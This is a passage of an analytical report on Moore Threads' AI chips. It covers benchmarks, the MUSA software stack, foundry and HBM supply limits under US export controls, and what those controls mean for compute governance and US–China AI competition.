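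This is good evidence that the Moore Threads cards calculate correctly and that a thousand of them can finish a training job, but it isn't evidence of their speed, particularly as the developers used twice as many Moore Threads cards. They also started from an existing vision-language model of modest size, which is far easier than training a leading model from scratch.

In *MusaCoder*, Moore Threads researchers Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the company's GPUs to train models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters to write GPU code. They did only post-training, which improves an existing model through examples and trial and error. The larger model outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on KernelBench, a test of GPU programming, and on a version adapted to Moore Threads' platform. The scores mainly reflect the training method, but they also show that the hardware can handle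 reinforcement learning, in which a model writes code, runs it and learns from the outcome.

The evidence for the largest training runs comes only from Moore Threads. The company says it trained a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a cluster of 10,000 S5000s, and that the loss over the first 30,000 steps stayed within 0.6% of a run on foreign flagship chips. It also says a cluster of this size reaches up to 95% of the speed that perfect scaling would give. It reports 61.83 samples per second and an MFU of 51% for a much smaller job, training the video model Wan2.1 on 16 cards, but gives no results from another chip for comparison.

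The white paper describes a test of inference (running a finished model) that used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 48 S5000s. Sixteen cards processed prompts and 32 generated answers. With prompts of 64,000 tokens, each eight-card server processing prompts handled 95,920 tokens per second, and the first token of the answer arrived within six seconds for half of the requests. With prompts of 400,000 tokens, the rate fell to 44,206 tokens per second.

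These speeds are inflated because the testers had already cached 90% of each prompt. At the shorter length, each card was processing only about 1,200 new tokens per second. The testers also requested only one token of output, which left the S5000's weaker stage almost untested, and they did not test the proposed combination with a high-bandwidth CUDA card. 每日经济新闻's *单季营收同比增长逾17倍、提前扭亏为盈！摩尔线程三季报迎来兑现时刻* (2026), published in the newspaper's promotional column, reports that a mixed system of this kind already handles real traffic for a leading model developer. Published speeds and costs from that service would be more informative than the benchmark.

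### CUDA and MUSA

Nvidia's software advantage comes from several layers of CUDA. At the lowest layer, engineers write kernels, small programs that thousands of GPU threads run at once, and a compiler turns them into instructions for Nvidia chips. The next layer consists of libraries of kernels that Nvidia has already tuned, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural networks. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a programming framework that calls these libraries for them.

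Moore Threads' platform, MUSA, has its own version of each layer. To move a CUDA program to MUSA, a developer runs a tool called MUSIFY, which replaces Nvidia-specific code with the MUSA equivalent. The MUSA compiler then builds the program for Moore Threads' chips, using Moore Threads' libraries in place of Nvidia's. A plug-in called Torch-MUSA connects PyTorch to the same libraries, so ordinary PyTorch code may need little change. MUSIFY works on source code, so a company that has only the compiled version of a program cannot convert it this way.

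Moore Threads says that MUSIFY reduces weeks of work to hours and makes migration possible "at near-zero cost". That may be true of getting standard code to run, but making it run fast is harder, because a good kernel divides its work to suit a particular chip's memory and processing units. New AI models also introduce operations that no library yet covers. Cheng and colleagues, who work for Moore Threads, call the manual engineering needed to move and optimise such operations across platforms a major challenge.

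Their answer is to have AI write the kernels. In early experiments their model got almost nothing right on several basic groups of operations, especially variants of convolution, which is common in image processing, so they trained it much more on those. If AI can write fast kernels for any chip, CUDA will protect Nvidia less. That would help Moore Threads gain on Nvidia, but it would also help Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia's other rivals, so Moore Threads might not gain on them.

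Two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, also officially support the company's hardware, according to 每日经济新闻. Customers can therefore use familiar tools instead of a special Moore Threads version. They cannot infer from this support how fast a model will run, or whether every feature works as well as on Nvidia hardware.

Similarly, release-day support for new DeepSeek and Qwen models shows that engineers had the necessary operations working by the time the public could download the models. It doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, trained anything on Moore Threads' chips, or that many people run the models on them. Chi reports that Cambricon has adapted its chips to the same families of models, so this support gives Moore Threads little advantage over Chinese competitors.

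Chi also repeats the company's statement that MUSA supports more than 800,000 developers. In its annual report four months earlier, the company counted 450,000 "developers and learners" around Moore Academy, its training platform, and described a programme that reaches more than 200 universities. If the new figure continues that count, it includes many students who may never have written a program for a Moore Threads card. The number of people who regularly publish or maintain MUSA code would be a better measure, and it is probably far smaller.

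### Huagang, the next architecture

Moore Threads announced its fifth architecture, Huagang, at a developer conference in Beijing on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nvidia Billionaire Unveils New AI Chips After China IPO Debut* (2025) quotes Zhang's hope that Chinese developers would "no longer need to wait for advanced foreign products". The company planned two chips, Huashan for training and running AI models and Lushan for graphics. It said Huagang would handle number formats from 4-bit to 64-bit and support clusters of more than 100,000 cards. JD Cloud plans to build a cluster of that size with the company.

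The company also claims 50% more computing power for a given chip area and a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the first claim is true, a chip as large as the S5000's would have a TPP of about 12,000, still below the H100's. Moore Threads could go higher by using a larger chip or joining several in one package. The efficiency claim is too vague to use because the annual report doesn't specify a task or a baseline.

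A year after the announcement, the graphics chip, Lushan, is closer to release than the AI chip, Huashan. The annual report still described both as future products. At its September results briefing, the company said it expected to launch Lushan at the end of 2026 and would announce a sales date later. *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB* (Downing, 2026) reports a teaser for a launch on 29 December. On 1 December, Zhang told investors to expect a Huagang GPU within the year, according to a machine-written news flash from DoNews. The flash describes graphics features, so he was probably referring to Lushan. None of these statements gives a launch date for Huashan.

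Moore Threads advertises Lushan as 15 times faster in games and 50 times faster in ray tracing (the simulation of light) than the MTT S80, its gaming card from 2022. The S80 is a low base for comparison. The company's listing documents put the S80's basic arithmetic speed close to that of Nvidia's mid-range RTX 3060, according to Webull's *Moore Thread Science and Technology Innovation Board IPO*.

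### How many years behind?

Moore Threads sharply narrowed its gap with Nvidia between 2023 and 2024. Its 2023 chip, the S4000, was at least six years behind, with slower 16-bit arithmetic, lower memory bandwidth and slower chip-to-chip links than Nvidia's 2017 V100. The S5000, released in 2024, was two to four years behind in arithmetic speed, falling between the A100 and H100, but its memory bandwidth was still below the A100's.

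The gap has grown again since then, because Nvidia has released faster chips and Moore Threads has not. In 2024 the S5000 had about half the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H200, but it has less than a quarter of the speed of the newer B300. At the end of 2026 it still trails the H100, which is four years old. Huashan could reverse this, but the lag will keep growing until the chip is released.

The company's youth explains most of the early gap. Moore Threads launched the S4000 two months after the Entity Listing, so its engineers must have designed it while they could still use TSMC. The chip's TPP was also a third of the 4,800 limit, so Moore Threads could legally have built a much faster chip, but three years after its founding it had not yet managed to.

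The controls matter more for the S5000 and its successors. The S5000's TPP of about 8,000 is over the limit, so even an unlisted Chinese designer would need a licence to have TSMC make it. Better engineering cannot remove that barrier, which leaves Moore Threads dependent on the process nodes and memory it can get in China. Huawei is older and far richer, but McGuire expects it to fall further behind Nvidia as well, which suggests that inexperience is not the main obstacle at this level.

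US rules do not stop Moore Threads from writing compilers and libraries. Most of the software gap comes from Nvidia's head start, since it released CUDA in 2007, thirteen years before Zhang founded Moore Threads. The controls may even be helping to close that gap, because Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have more reason to port their code. Huashan should make the causes of the hardware gap easier to separate. If Moore Threads finishes the design but cannot get enough chips made, the controls are the more likely cause, while a late or faulty design would suggest that the problem lies with the company.

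## Foundries, memory and control over Chinese AI compute

Whether Moore Threads can deliver Huashan in quantity depends on a chain of suppliers, and US rules act on every link.

| Stage | What happens | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software and license some ready-made circuit blocks | The Entity Listing requires a licence for US software and circuit designs |
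| Manufacturing | A foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers | Any foundry using US tools needs a licence to supply Moore Threads |
| Chipmaking equipment | The foundry buys and maintains the machines that print, etch and inspect wafers | US, Dutch and Japanese controls limit what Chinese foundries can get |
| Memory | A memory maker supplies stacks of HBM | The United States has controlled HBM sales to all of China since December 2024 |
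| Packaging | A packaging firm joins the processor and memory into one unit | Foreign packagers need a licence, and Chinese ones cannot freely import HBM |

### After TSMC

A chip designed for TSMC cannot be made at another foundry without changes, because each foundry has its own rules for laying out transistors and wires. When Moore Threads lost access to TSMC in October 2023, it therefore had to redo engineering work as well as find a new manufacturer.

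Moore Threads wrote in its final prospectus that the Entity Listing restricted its purchases of American-made materials and its use of circuit designs and development tools containing US technology. It said it had adjusted its supply chain in response. Design tools are among the hardest inputs to replace. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that electronic design automation software relies on proprietary algorithms and on models of manufacturing processes built up over decades.

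The prospectus also shows that Moore Threads had to pay suppliers much earlier. Its prepayments rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 567 million a year later and 1.13 billion by mid-2025, more than its revenue for that half-year. The company attributed the increase to its growing need for materials and to changed conditions that obliged it to order ahead and pay part of the price upfront. It also came to rely more on related parties, meaning firms tied to it through ownership or management. Their share of its purchases rose from 7% in 2023 to 36% in 2024, then fell to 28% in the first half of 2025.

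Moore Threads kept spending heavily after its flotation. It reported using 1.49 billion yuan in cash in its operations in the first quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier (Moore Threads, 2026). This spending fits the "strategic stockpiling" the company later described, and it came well before the November rule.

Moore Threads' current foundry is most likely SMIC, but this is inferred. Miao Tianyi, a partner at the investment firm Pu Zhuo Capital, said that Moore Threads and other blacklisted designers now make their main products largely on Chinese production lines, according to Caijing's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026). SMIC runs the largest 7 nm line in China. The S5000's speed also suggests a process of about that generation, because it is four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, a very large 12 nm chip. Early S5000s could still have contained chips that TSMC made before Moore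 Threads was blacklisted.

### 7 nm chips without the best machines

Foundries use light to project a chip's pattern onto a wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019 at the US government's request. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their 193 nm light cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so SMIC divides the pattern among several exposures.

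Each exposure takes machine time and must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Small errors ruin chips, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work:

Cost per working chip = cost of a finished wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

If the yield were 40% instead of 80%, each working chip would cost twice as much, even if the wafers cost the same. The foundry would also get half as many working chips from the same machines, and it could not make up the shortfall with money alone if it cannot freely buy more machines.

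China depends on foreign suppliers more for equipment than for any other part of the chip supply chain. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. He also said that China still could not make chips at 5 nm or below, and that it probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's maintenance. When he testified, the Dutch and Japanese governments still largely allowed such maintenance, along with sales of some DUV machines. SMIC's most advanced factory could therefore keep expanding and improving its yields despite being cut off from US technology. McGuire was arguing for tighter rules, but his examples also show that the existing rules limit Chinese production while still allowing it to grow.

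Miao told Caijing in November 2026 that Chinese foundries could make 7 nm-class chips but lacked the capacity to supply every designer. They serve their biggest customers first, which favors Huawei, since it sells far more AI cards than Moore Threads. A foundry also learns more from a long run of one design than from short runs of many designs. A small firm can use money to improve its place in the queue, which may partly explain why Moore Threads announced plans in August for a second share listing, in Hong Kong. Caixin Global's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) links the plan to chip designers' competition for supply-chain resources.

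### When memory sets the limit

A foundry can make plenty of processors and still leave a designer with few AI chips to sell. Each processor needs several stacks of HBM:

Finished chips = the smaller of (working processors) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in September 2025 that memory would soon be Huawei's tighter limit. It expected CXMT, China's leading maker of the memory chips that go into HBM, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

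That forecast now looks too pessimistic about Huawei. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026. Even if that counts the two processors inside each 910C separately, it is far more than CXMT could supply with memory, based on SemiAnalysis's figure. Huawei presumably had larger stocks of foreign memory or more Chinese supply than SemiAnalysis expected, and it has announced its own HBM.

Chinese HBM was still scarce in late November 2026. 魏 reports that the brokerages CITIC Securities and Shenwan Hongyuan described a breakthrough in domestic HBM production as still to come. An industry analyst told him that investors should watch how suppliers allocate the available HBM. Allocation matters especially to Moore Threads, which has to compete with Huawei for both memory and foundry capacity.

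The S5000 very probably uses an older generation of HBM. Its 80 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth match five 16 GB stacks running at about 320 GB/s each. Nvidia's first A100 reached almost the same bandwidth with five stacks. The S4000, which uses ordinary graphics memory, has less than half that bandwidth.

The specifications do not show who made the memory. Moore Threads could have bought foreign stacks before the Entity Listing, obtained them through other Chinese firms before the December 2024 controls, or switched to a Chinese supplier. Press accounts that cover Moore Threads and MetaX together make the supplier harder to identify. *China's GPU Chip Startups Moore Threads and MetaX Tech File for IPOs* (Zhang, 2025) attributes the admission of dependence on imported HBM to MetaX's filing. It describes Moore Threads as using local substitutes and its own tools "where possible", which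 leaves open whether memory was an exception.

### The test of November 2026

The November rule on foundries offered a rough test of how far Chinese designers still depended on foreign manufacturing. On 19 November, the day it took effect, media reported that TSMC and Samsung had paused deliveries to some Chinese customers and applied for US licences. 魏 cautioned that separate rumours about Samsung investigating its Chinese customers remained unverified. Chinese chip shares fell sharply on 25 November, as Caijing reported:

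| Company | On the Entity List | Exchange | Change that day | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | Yes | Hong Kong | −24.7% | −81.6% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | No | Hong Kong | −18.5% | −85.6% |
| MetaX | No | Shanghai | −11.2% | −68.2% |
| Enflame | No | Shanghai | −8.2% | −45.2% |
| Moore Threads | Yes | Shanghai | −6.7% | −71.8% |
| Cambricon | Yes | Shanghai | −6.4% | not given |

Miao argued that the blacklisted firms had less to lose because they had already moved to Chinese production, while Iluvatar and Enflame could still use TSMC or other foreign foundries for their best chips. This is a plausible account of the supply chain, and Moore Threads' small fall seems to support it.

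The exchange on which a company's shares trade explains the falls in share prices much better than whether the company is on the Entity List. Hong Kong shares lost an average of 22% and Shanghai shares 8%, while the three blacklisted companies and the three others both fell by an average of 12.6%. Biren fell the most, although it joined the Entity List on the same day as Moore Threads. Moore Threads fell slightly less than an index of Chinese semiconductor shares, which lost 7.0%, so its fall may have little to do with the company itself.

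Biren had repeatedly sold new shares at a discount, and investors had heard rumours of a flaw in its next chip, which it denied. Investors were also worried about a possible glut of computing power. Two days earlier, Moore Threads had already hit its lowest price since listing, so one day's share prices are a poor measure.

The companies' own statements are more relevant, although all of them had reason to calm investors. Biren said it had already replaced the relevant components and services with domestic or in-house alternatives, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). 21st Century Business Herald reported that Chinese suppliers now make and package Biren's chips. Iluvatar and Enflame also said they were working with domestic suppliers. If firms like these lose their foreign options, they will need more capacity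 from the same Chinese foundries as Moore Threads. The rule could therefore hurt Moore Threads after all, because it already waits behind Huawei for that capacity and the queue would grow longer.

### A cluster of 100,000 cards

Moore Threads' largest announced project shows how much computing power could depend on this supply chain. JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD.com, plans a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs for training and running AI models, according to TechNode (2026). Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that Moore Threads has already deployed a cluster one-tenth that size.

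TechNode does not name the chip. If it is the S5000, the cluster's peak 16-bit computing power would equal that of about 51,000 H200s:

100,000 × 8,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP ≈ 51,000

It would equal only about 33,000 when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. Using Huashan would raise the first figure to about 76,000, assuming the rough TPP of 12,000 that the company's claims imply.

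Supplying the cards will be hard. The order is probably for more than twice as many cards as Moore Threads shipped in 2025. At five HBM stacks per card, it would also require 500,000 stacks, a quarter of what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026.

The cluster would be large by Chinese standards, though not unique. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a cluster from the server maker Sugon as China's first domestically produced one with 100,000 cards. American sites are much bigger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

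National totals can still mislead because, CSIS argues, China doesn't have to match the American total and needs only enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up. CSIS judged that China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 GPUs, then the size of the largest American ones. The Horinger estimate suggests that the cluster size needed to keep up has since grown much faster than China's ability to build it.

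### Which controls reach a Chinese chip

Governments can use AI chips to monitor or limit who builds powerful AI, an approach called compute governance. Many of the tools for doing this work through Nvidia. The US government can block a sale of Nvidia's chips or attach conditions to it, and could also require location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with trusted servers and the delay shows roughly where it is. These checks require the manufacturer's cooperation, which US law can compel from Nvidia but not from Moore Threads.

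The US foreign direct product rule covers chips that SMIC makes for Moore Threads with American tools, just as it covers those from TSMC. But it is harder to enforce against SMIC. TSMC has American customers and suppliers to lose, whereas SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, and BIS cannot inspect a data centre in Beijing. The JD Cloud cluster would have about 67 times the computing power at which US rules now require a licence for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies. If JD Cloud builds it in China with Chinese chips, the licence requirement will have no practical effect on it.

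Beijing could impose controls of its own. Moore Threads advertises that the S5000's processor has a security and reliability certificate from a Chinese state testing centre, so the government already has a channel for setting technical requirements. The results of any location checks or usage reports would then go to the Chinese government, and other countries would see them only under an agreement.

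Limits on equipment and memory still constrain China because they apply before a chip is made. They reduce the number of chips China can make but do not determine who gets them, so a hospital and a military laboratory compete for the same smaller supply. The US can, at least in principle, distinguish between the two when it licenses exports of Nvidia chips.

### More time, or less leverage

Supporters of controls can argue that a larger lead makes AI safer. An American developer may be more willing to delay a risky model if its rival is two years behind rather than two months. Fewer companies at the frontier would also make it easier to agree on common limits.

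This depends on the leader using its lead for safety, and advocates of controls often have other goals. McGuire defends the controls as a way to preserve American technological and military advantages. CSIS describes strategists who expect the first country with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) to found a "hundred-year dynasty", and someone who believes that will use a lead to develop AI faster.

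The opposing argument is that controls weaken the influence they rely on. Each Chinese customer that moves from Nvidia to Moore Threads leaves the part of the market that US licences can control, and will have less reason to return once its software runs on MUSA. The controls also strain relations between the two countries. Caijing reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule departed from an understanding between their leaders. An agreement to limit AI would require each side to know roughly how many chips the other has, but CSIS expects China to hide its production and its largest clusters. China would probably keep these secret even without controls, but controls give it more reason to do so.

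Moore Threads' growth supports the second argument about chip sales, but it does much less to weaken US leverage over equipment, because the company's Chinese suppliers still need foreign machines. How long that leverage lasts depends on how soon China can replace them. ASML's chief executive has put China 10 to 15 years behind. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was aiming to make 5 nm chips with its own EUV technology by 2026, but in November of that year Miao said China still lacked EUV machines. Huawei therefore appears to be late, which gives Washington more time to offer access to equipment or maintenance in exchange for limits that both sides can verify, an offer it could not make once Chinese factories no longer needed the machines.
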